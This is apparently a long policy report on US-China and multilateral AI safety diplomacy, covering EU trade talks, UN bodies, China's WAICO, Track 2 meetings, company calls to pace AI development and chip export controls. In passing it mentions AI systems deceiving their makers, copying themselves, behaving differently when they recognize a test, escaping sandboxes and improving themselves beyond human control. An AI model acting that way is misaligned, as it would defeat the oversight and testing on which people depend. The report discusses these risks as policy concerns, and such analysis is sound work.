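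Six days after the cancelled date, however, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, received China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, in Brussels for the first round of new ministerial consultations. According to the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Šefčovič and Minister Wang* (2026), they wanted to make the relationship more stable and balanced. Sözcü's *AB ile Çin ticaret ilişkilerini dengelemek için ortak çalışma başlattı* lists the four subjects they gave their officials, which did not include AI safety: the trade balance, export controls, intellectual property, and reform of the World Trade Organization.

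Despite this omission, Beijing evidently has no objection in principle to discussing AI dangers in trade talks, since Wang's ministry treats the AI dialogue with Washington as part of a very similar trade mechanism. It may see little reason to discuss them with the EU, which has few companies near the frontier and can restrict China's supply of chips only by withholding the Dutch machines that make them. The EU also has its trade deficit with China, about €1 billion a day, to raise in such talks.

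European officials would still have something to contribute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Under the code, developers have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death.

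The incident channel between the United States and China still lacks such thresholds and deadlines. A Chinese company that sells a frontier model in Europe has the same duties under the AI Act as an American one, so the EU has a legal claim to information that the United States and China have not promised each other. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it mostly would not apply to an accident with an unreleased model in a Chinese laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

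### Europe between its ally and its rival

American officials would prefer Europe to side with the United States. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told a conference in Brussels in June 2026 that "we're in an AI war with China," according to TAG24's *EU should side with Washington in "AI war" with China*. He was worried about a European plan, published that week, to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology. Companies from outside the EU supply more than 80% of its digital products and services, and some Europeans fear that Trump could cut off their access to American cloud computing.

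European governments also disagree among themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* finds that the EU has no unified position on China and that American policy is too unpredictable to align with. European leaders worry that the United States could change any part of that policy in a deal with China. The EU has not joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains.

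The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines and is already barred from selling its best ones to China. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to apply US restrictions, which could also limit the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already have. On 30 November, Šefčovič said that allies should agree on such controls and avoid "any sense of imposition", according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). He added that he shared the US aim of preventing the misuse of advanced technology.

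If the Dutch government gave in to American pressure over export controls and ASML lost sales to China, Trump could then relax America's own controls to get a trade deal with Xi. Europe would have lost those sales for a policy that the United States had abandoned. The officials who lead the AI dialogue also negotiate on trade, so Europeans cannot be sure that safety talks will stay separate from a bargain over chips.

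This helps explain the cool European reaction to the Washington summit of September 2026. The Business Times' *No seat, no cards at the table* reported that no European leader applauded the summit and that the Commission kept quiet. Alicia García-Herrero, the economist who had a sceptical explanation for Xi's warmth in Shenzhen, called Europe "non-existent" as a partner in the debates on AI. In The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, she argued that neither power intends to slow down and that the rest of the world is not part of the conversation. According to Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi*, the Bloomberg columnist Lionel Laurent expects the EU merely to apply other people's rules if Washington and Beijing ever jointly decide how fast the most advanced models should develop,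 though he doubts that they will get that far.

These are commentators, and they worry more about trade than about AI safety. So far the two powers have agreed on an incident channel and further meetings, which would benefit Europe without requiring it to give anything up. European governments have reason to welcome these steps, and their silence may have had more to do with tariffs and Ukraine. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, the Commission again declined to judge the results, though its spokesman stressed the EU's support for the United Nations, according to Fakti's *Brussels Does Not Comment on Trump's Friendships*.

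The EU's heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI that same month, in Dublin. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his warnings about losing control of AI, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. Afterwards, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke mainly about investment, including about €30 billion for seven large computing centres, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, an obvious occasion to ask for a place in international safety talks if they want one.

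### The Brussels talks of December 2026

American and European diplomats met in Brussels in the first week of December for the eighth round of their dialogue on China, the first since September 2024. At the seventh round, both sides still stressed the need to keep channels to Beijing open, according to EEAS's *EU-US* (2024). A meeting planned for the first half of 2025 never happened. During their tariff negotiations with Trump, European officials repeatedly suggested China as common ground, but the Americans turned them down. Washington then approached Brussels in autumn 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

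There is no sign that AI was on the agenda. Shorouk News's summary of the State Department's readout lists strategic assessments of China, economic security and foreign policy. Before the meeting, UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China* named tariffs, chipmaking equipment, critical minerals and excess industrial capacity as the issues between the two sides. "Economic security" could easily include AI chips, and under Biden the dialogue had grown to cover standards for future technologies. But a discussion of which machines ASML may service in China is about staying ahead of Beijing rather than working with it to prevent accidents.

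The United States and the EU have partly exchanged roles on China since 2024. Noah Barkin, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, recalls that Biden's officials used to urge a hesitant EU to take the economic risks from China more seriously. He now sees a more coherent strategy in Brussels and mixed signals from Washington. The EU could still support AI safety talks with China while getting tougher on it in trade, as Washington has done, but nobody in Brussels seems to have publicly made that argument to the Americans.

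### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating two AI bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others share experience and, in the words of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, try to "build common approaches". Spain, an EU member, and Costa Rica guided the resolution through the Assembly.

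The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. It requested a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. The Uruguayan delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote.

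Europe voted with China and against the United States, but the vote was about a panel that writes reports, whose members serve in a personal capacity and cannot bind anyone. A further 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so even among countries that want a say in AI, many did not treat the appointment as urgent. The American objection is better evidence of policy, because the United States opposed a UN body for studying AI risks in February but accepted a dialogue with China about them in May. Trump's officials appear to object much more to being one vote among many than to talking to China.

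The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU and called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The recurring themes were gaps between rich and poor countries, infrastructure, human rights, children and cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. How to keep frontier models from helping someone build a weapon was a small part of the programme.

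António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has tried to bring AI's gravest dangers into the UN's work. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A few days later he urged leaders to regulate AI in his last address to the General Assembly (Slodkowski's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026)). Speaking to the Security Council on 24 November, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks, and credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

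Guterres's demands go well beyond anything the United States and China have discussed in public. Independent oversight would be a difficult commitment, because a government would have to let outsiders examine what its companies are building. China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, so it should find his proposals harder to refuse than Trump does, but no Chinese official appears to have accepted outside checks on Chinese models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may not make the same demands.

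### China's organization and the countries in between

In Shanghai in July 2026, China and its partners founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Its 29 founding countries are to promote cooperation and global governance from a headquarters in Shanghai, and they promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South (mostly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

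Arab48 lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among WAICO's founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. If China is not one of those twelve, adding it brings the total to 29, the full number of founders, so the United States, Britain and the EU members are not among them. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a way to shape AI governance outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He may have preferred a Chinese-led organization that refers to the UN Charter to one that does not.

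Many members probably joined for practical reasons. Xi offered developing countries a total of 5,000 training places over five years, and cooperation with regional bodies such as the African Union. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that he also called for keeping AI under human control and objected to defining national security too broadly in AI. A country can agree to all of this without having a view on frontier models. Whether WAICO does much about safety will depend on its work programme, which it has not yet presented.

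India wants a say in the rules for AI but has avoided depending on either the United States or China. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the one in New Delhi, where his government stressed wider access to AI. India joined Pax Silica the same week. It had also backed a July 2025 statement by BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and Brazil, which placed the UN at the centre of AI governance. India can therefore work with the United States on supply chains and with China on global rules, but it would lose some of that freedom if the two countries settled matters between themselves.

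Singapore has discussed AI governance with both Washington and Beijing, and in 2024 it published an AI handbook with Rwanda for other small countries. It can't make the two powers accept anything, but both already send people there, so it could plausibly host talks if they ever want to meet on neutral ground. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, takes a more combative approach, urging "middle powers" to band together and warning that countries that are not at the table are on the menu. Laurent doesn't think such a group would be a miracle solution, because he considers partnerships of this kind inherently unstable.

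### Two powers or many

Those who favour talks between only the United States and China point out that companies in these two countries build nearly all the frontier models, so an understanding between the two governments would cover most of the risk even if nobody else joined. Two delegations can also meet within weeks and keep secrets. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials also argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about America, and neither side would speak as freely in front of 163 delegations.

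A simple calculation shows the difficulty of large numbers. Suppose that each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given text. The chance that all of them accept it is

0.95² = 0.90 for two governments,

0.95²⁹ = 0.23 for the 29 founders of WAICO, and

0.95¹⁹³ = 0.00005 for every member of the UN.

Large conferences reach agreement more often than this calculation implies, because governments influence one another and can decide by majority. They often do so by removing whatever any country objects to, as seems to have happened with the New Delhi declaration. But the calculation also overstates the chance of a two-power agreement, because the United States and China are rivals. If each had only an even chance of accepting the other's terms, they would agree 25% of the time, only slightly more often than 29 countries that were each very likely to accept.

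The case for a wider forum is that an AI accident could harm people outside the United States and China. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered an Australian health insurance service, and Australia is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. The channel would at least have been relevant if the service had been Chinese. A country that bears such risks has a fair claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable and how soon others must warn it.

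Third countries can also make an agreement work or fail. Criminals can run a freely downloadable model from almost anywhere. Any serious limit on computing power would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, which supply machines and chips that neither the United States nor China can yet replace. A forum with many members can also keep meeting when the United States and China are not talking to each other, though this helps only if both still attend. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) compares that summer's gatherings, including the G7 summit in France, the UN dialogue in Geneva and the Shanghai conference. Only the UN had both countries as members, since China does not belong to the G7 and the United States is not in WAICO.

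Guterres said in September that the countries with the most advanced AI should make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, and that a later summit should have "everybody on board" (Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*). The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a precedent for this sequence. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks in Moscow, after years of slower talks in Geneva, and then opened it to all countries. More than 100 signed. France and China, which had not taken part in the negotiations, refused and continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

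Starting with two governments is better for incident warnings, because it takes little more than two duty officers and an agreed list of events. Rules on which models a company may release would affect far more countries, and those left out would have good reason to resist. Washington and Beijing could partly address that objection with little effort by promising to warn any third country whose systems an incident affects, but neither has publicly offered to do so.

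## Scientists, companies and unofficial meetings

Experts from the United States and China kept meeting about AI during the 28 months when their governments held no formal talks on it. Scientists from both countries signed joint statements, and in July 2026 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the US government to help make an international slowdown possible. These people broadly agree about what could go wrong but disagree about whether anyone should slow down. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, support slowing down, while several prominent Chinese advisers oppose it.

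### From a private meeting to a negotiation

An idea from an unofficial meeting can reach a formal negotiation in about five steps. Suppose some experts want the two governments to agree on when an AI incident is serious enough to report.

1. A university or think tank invites scholars, engineers and retired officers from both countries to a private meeting, where nobody may quote anyone else by name afterwards.
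2. They work out what each side means by its terms, for example whether an "incident" includes a model that escaped from a test but did no damage.
3. Someone floats a proposal, such as a warning within 24 hours.
4. The participants tell officials at home how the other side reacted.
5. Officials put the idea, usually in a changed form, to the other government.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese rules apply it to political dangers as well as technical ones. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standard that warns developers about models able to deceive humans or copy themselves. The standard also lists content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. An American who proposed joint work on "AI safety" could therefore seem to be offering help with censorship.

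Raising a proposal privately spares both governments embarrassment. If the Chinese participants reject the 24-hour deadline, there has been no official proposal from Washington for Beijing to refuse. But outsiders can't check what happened. In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, co-hosted a closed workshop in Singapore with more than 20 specialists. Concordia published a summary without names and warned that the participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

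The fourth step fails if officials don't want to listen. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes part in unofficial talks. In an NPR report carried by KPBS, he said that they can gain time and prepare for official contacts but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants say that the Trump administration is less interested in these talks than earlier administrations were.

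### Two accounts from participants

After 2022, US officials came up with ideas for restoring military contacts with China and tested them in unofficial "Track 2" meetings before negotiating formally, according to Sarah Beran, who was then on the National Security Council. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the contacts when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

Beran describes a specific action she took in office, which makes her account more credible than general praise for dialogue. But other obstacles were also removed in 2023. American cabinet members began visiting Beijing again, and in October China dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu. Beijing had cited American sanctions on him as a reason for refusing a meeting. The unofficial talks may have shaped the American proposal without affecting when China accepted it. Beran is also about to become president of the National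 Committee on US-China Relations, which runs Track 2 talks and has an interest in their reputation.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center until 2020, told NPR that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that subject at the Track 2 level. The timing is consistent with his claim, since Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution began their talks on AI and international security in October 2019, five years before Biden and Xi met in Lima.

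However, the United States had already adopted the same rule for its own nuclear weapons in 2022, so only China's agreement in 2024 needs explaining. Years of private discussion could have assured Beijing that the rule would not restrict its other military uses of AI. Xi could also simply have wanted an easy success with a departing president.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses both the Lima statement and Track 2 talks in a June 2026 essay. He writes that such talks can build an expert consensus that eventually supports official ones, but he doesn't claim that they produced the Lima statement. No serving official of either government appears to have publicly confirmed Beran's or Shanahan's account. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence against these accounts, because governments seldom credit private meetings for their agreements. It is reasonable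 to believe that the unofficial talks helped, but Shanahan's claim that the statement was "only possible" because of them remains unproven.

### What scientists have asked for together

The best-known series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua started it with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They have held five meetings.

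- Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023: Participants wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define "red lines" and be able to shut down any system that crossed one.
- Beijing, March 2024: They proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.
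- Venice, September 2024: They called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, for developers to show national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines, and for research into verification.
- Shanghai, July 2025: They concentrated on misaligned AI and again called for red lines that countries could verify.
- London, 2026: They signed a declaration on losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

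The Venice proposals would require the most from governments and companies. A developer would have to show that its system was safe, whereas under most current rules an authority has to find a danger before it can act. The signatories also wanted an international body, which could later enforce the rules by making market access depend on compliance, so a country that refused checks would lose sales (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted such measures.

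Many of the same people signed the five statements, so they are not five separate pieces of evidence. Yao signed the first three, and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The organizers also choose their guests for a purpose. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* is a guide for people who run such meetings. It mainly covers events about catastrophic risks from misaligned AI and aims to help them reduce those risks as effectively as possible. A scientist who considers such risks fanciful has little reason to attend and is unlikely to get an invitation.

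The Chinese participants have influential contacts. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who helped draft the Beijing statement, advises China's State Council, and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, attended the same meeting (Bit Wise, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, 2024). But their influence is hard to show. The Chinese standard that mentions self-copying models came out shortly before the Beijing meeting. That makes the red lines look less foreign to Beijing, but the scientists may have been repeating a concern that officials already shared rather than changing anyone's mind.

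In 2024, Wasil and Durgin looked for similar concerns outside these meetings by searching for public statements about extreme AI risks from policymakers, senior academics and company experts. They used Chinese terms such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment", and compared the results with American testimony and policy papers. They found warnings on both sides about AI escaping human control. Scientists at Peking University, for example, had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default.

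Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged risks from AI, and they describe their method as subjective. The method could show that influential people in the United States and China had these worries, but not how common the worries were. They attribute outright concern about existential risk in China to an influential minority of scholars.

### Tsinghua, Brookings and the meetings of 2026

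Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy had held 14 rounds of talks with Brookings by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Each side also published three reports on AI terminology. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that recent Track 2 talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in biology and ways to build confidence between the two countries.

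In his essay, Sun proposes that other nuclear powers adopt the Lima principle and that it be extended to other strategic weapons. He thinks discussion of that extension could begin in Track 2. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and suggests instead that experts break the use of a nuclear weapon down into separate steps and look for the risks in each. Five months later, Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which also goes beyond nuclear weapons. Sun's proposal may have influenced it, but the two governments could easily have thought of the idea themselves.

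Xiao and Sun are not neutral observers of their own government. Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset and says Beijing has repeatedly shown that it is open to dialogue. Chinese academics at state universities generally need approval before they meet foreigners abroad on sensitive subjects. Their attendance is therefore some evidence of the position of the authorities, who could have stopped it, but their public statements are a less reliable guide to their private views. American professors are freer, so their attendance is almost no evidence of the White House's position.

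In the summer of 2026, Samm Sacks heard what she called "a sense of shared vulnerability" in Track 2 talks in Shanghai and Beijing. Shanahan also noticed a change, with Chinese participants telling him, in effect, that they knew they were behind in some areas but that AI was too important not to discuss. These are impressions from two Americans who favour dialogue, but they are more informative than formal statements because the Chinese participants were admitting a weakness.

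Shanghai's annual World AI Conference also draws so many foreign experts that organizers hold private policy discussions around it, and China's premier, Li Qiang, opened the 2025 conference (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). This official backing makes it easier for Chinese experts to attend and for the authorities to decide who meets whom.

American experts publicly discussed the next step at a Brookings event in October 2026. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that technical specialists compare how they test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and how they build "sandboxes", closed environments meant to contain a model (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Neither exchange would oblige a country to limit its AI. Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow who favours limited information sharing, stressed that official talks still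 matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". If he is right, unofficial talks with China depend on the government's approval even when no official attends.

### What the American companies want

OpenAI's leaders proposed international limits on AI in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), years before the dialogue with China. They suggested that developers might agree on a maximum yearly increase in the capability of frontier systems, and they expected the world to need an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

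On 28 July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" revived the idea of limiting the pace of AI development. The 1,134 initial signatories worked for leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (AI research done by AI). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but others would have to decide whether to use it. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

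Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why they need such tools. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 3, and if both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they slowed down together than if they both raced.

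Now suppose that they agree to slow down and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, after which both race and gain 1. Cheating is then worth on average

4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*,

which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if *q* is above one-third. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 9*q*, and inspectors would have to catch more than seven cheats in nine. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who attach enormous value to leading in AI should also demand excellent verification. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the American government use its dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

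Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and set out his own plan in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He also proposed banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义* reported that he expected such measures to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years.

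Amodei thus supports safety talks with China, but on terms that Beijing has good reason to dislike. He repeated both positions on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he welcomed the incident channel and argued for maintaining export controls. He rejected a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that his plan relies on a closed group of states, although an AI disaster would not stop at the group's borders.

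On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass people and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new threshold (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). They addressed these proposals, which included common standards for developers, to the industry rather than specifically to the US and Chinese governments.

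OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days. None of these steps is a commitment to China or depends on what Chinese companies do, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic would accept in an international agreement.

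The companies also have commercial reasons to prefer some rules to others. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would protect their lead over Chinese competitors. The proposals that would burden only their competitors therefore deserve the most suspicion. These motives don't make the companies' warnings false. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have signed the letter and kept training, so the delays are better evidence of sincerity than the essays.

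### Agreement on risks and disagreement on pace

Chinese state media made this accusation immediately. On 14 September, China Daily called the American proposals "self-serving" and compared the companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. But the same day, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework that warned of the danger Amodei had described. The body found that AI showed a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones, and that progress might exceed human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

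Sun told Lianhe Zaobao that the two sides disagree about how safety relates to development and who defines the rules, not about whether safety is needed. He conceded that some of Amodei's measures could have legitimate security reasons, but said they would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they slowed China down.

The same division appeared at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, organized by three universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests.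 But he called for mandatory incident reporting. Panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement (Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

Chinese experts also have interests at stake. China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by about 15% in early 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October. A slowdown now would halt China just as it was catching up. Gao and Gong's position was also close to that of Chinese state media, so their remarks are a better guide to what Beijing will accept than to what Chinese scientists privately believe.

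Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that a company may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems, because nobody can identify them before they are built. Xue came close to identifying this difficulty in Gao's position. Amodei would slow development until testing catches up, while Xue seems to prefer stronger continuous monitoring of how models behave, according to DonanımHaber. These approaches overlap more than the public quarrel suggests, since Amodei's embedded evaluators and Gong's mandatory reports would both help outsiders learn about dangerous behaviour early. The remaining dispute is whether development should wait for the findings.

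The two governments can postpone that dispute for some time, since neither incident warnings nor technical exchanges require a speed limit. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and spoke at the Brookings event, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. In Hong Kong, Gong made a similarly modest request for the incident channel, asking the two countries to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report.

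## Why talks stop and what has kept them going

Since 2022 China has broken off security talks with the United States twice, both times over Taiwan. The first official talks on AI lapsed after one meeting, though neither government cancelled them. The talks that began in September 2026 have continued so far, amid disputes at least as serious. Officials and analysts have suggested several reasons why they have continued, which can be tested against the earlier failures.

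### The disputes of late 2026

The newest dispute is about computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia, for example, and train its model over the internet. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule against this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance".

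This unit is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

A Chinese start-up could rent a few hundred H200s without creating a problem for the data centre. A company training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips, would need its supplier to get a licence. Splitting the work between sites would not avoid this, because the limit applies to linked data centres together, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will consider applications case by case (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)), so the rule could be strict or lenient in practice.

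Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule will start to affect many Chinese companies only after the trade truce expires. On 17 November the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. When the rule took effect two days later, the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, again objected to the recent American restrictions but also asked for more communication through the two countries' new trade council (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*).

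Also on 16 November, news came that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, had agreed to protect AI technology that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. They plan joint working groups, including one on AI safety and resilience, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). The United States is therefore starting to discuss AI safety with a group that excludes China while also discussing it with China.

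Trump has left the chip market partly open. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and Bessent expects that policy to continue, according to 世界新聞網's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*. He says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips. If that is the reason, Washington has less to offer Beijing than in 2024, at least until it is willing to sell better chips. Trump told Fox News that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

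Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is partly a response to the shortage of chips, since it makes training cheaper. In spring 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Beijing stopped Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. On 21 July Bessent said that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese developers had built their models on American ones, Asia Times reported. Reuters reported the same day that he would also lead AI talks with China.

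Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, came under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. It says that it obeys American export rules (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*). Bessent complained that four American agencies wanted to blacklist the company but that Commerce had not done it.

The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025 was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September Bessent would not confirm an extension, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The two governments eventually extended it by only two months. An American trade investigation under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices, is nearly finished. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, warned that the truce could change as a result, according to a headline in 世界新聞網.

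Taiwan has attracted less attention than chips in recent months, but Beijing formally suspended security talks with Washington twice after 2021, both times over American support for the island. China claims Taiwan, and the United States sells it weapons.

### Four cases

The table compares two suspensions with the two attempts at official AI talks.

| Case | Dispute | Level of the talks | Leaders' backing | Chips on the agenda | What happened |
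|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military contacts, August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Commanders and defence officials | General support, but no summit commitment to protect them | No | China cancelled them, and the presidents agreed to restore them in November 2023 |
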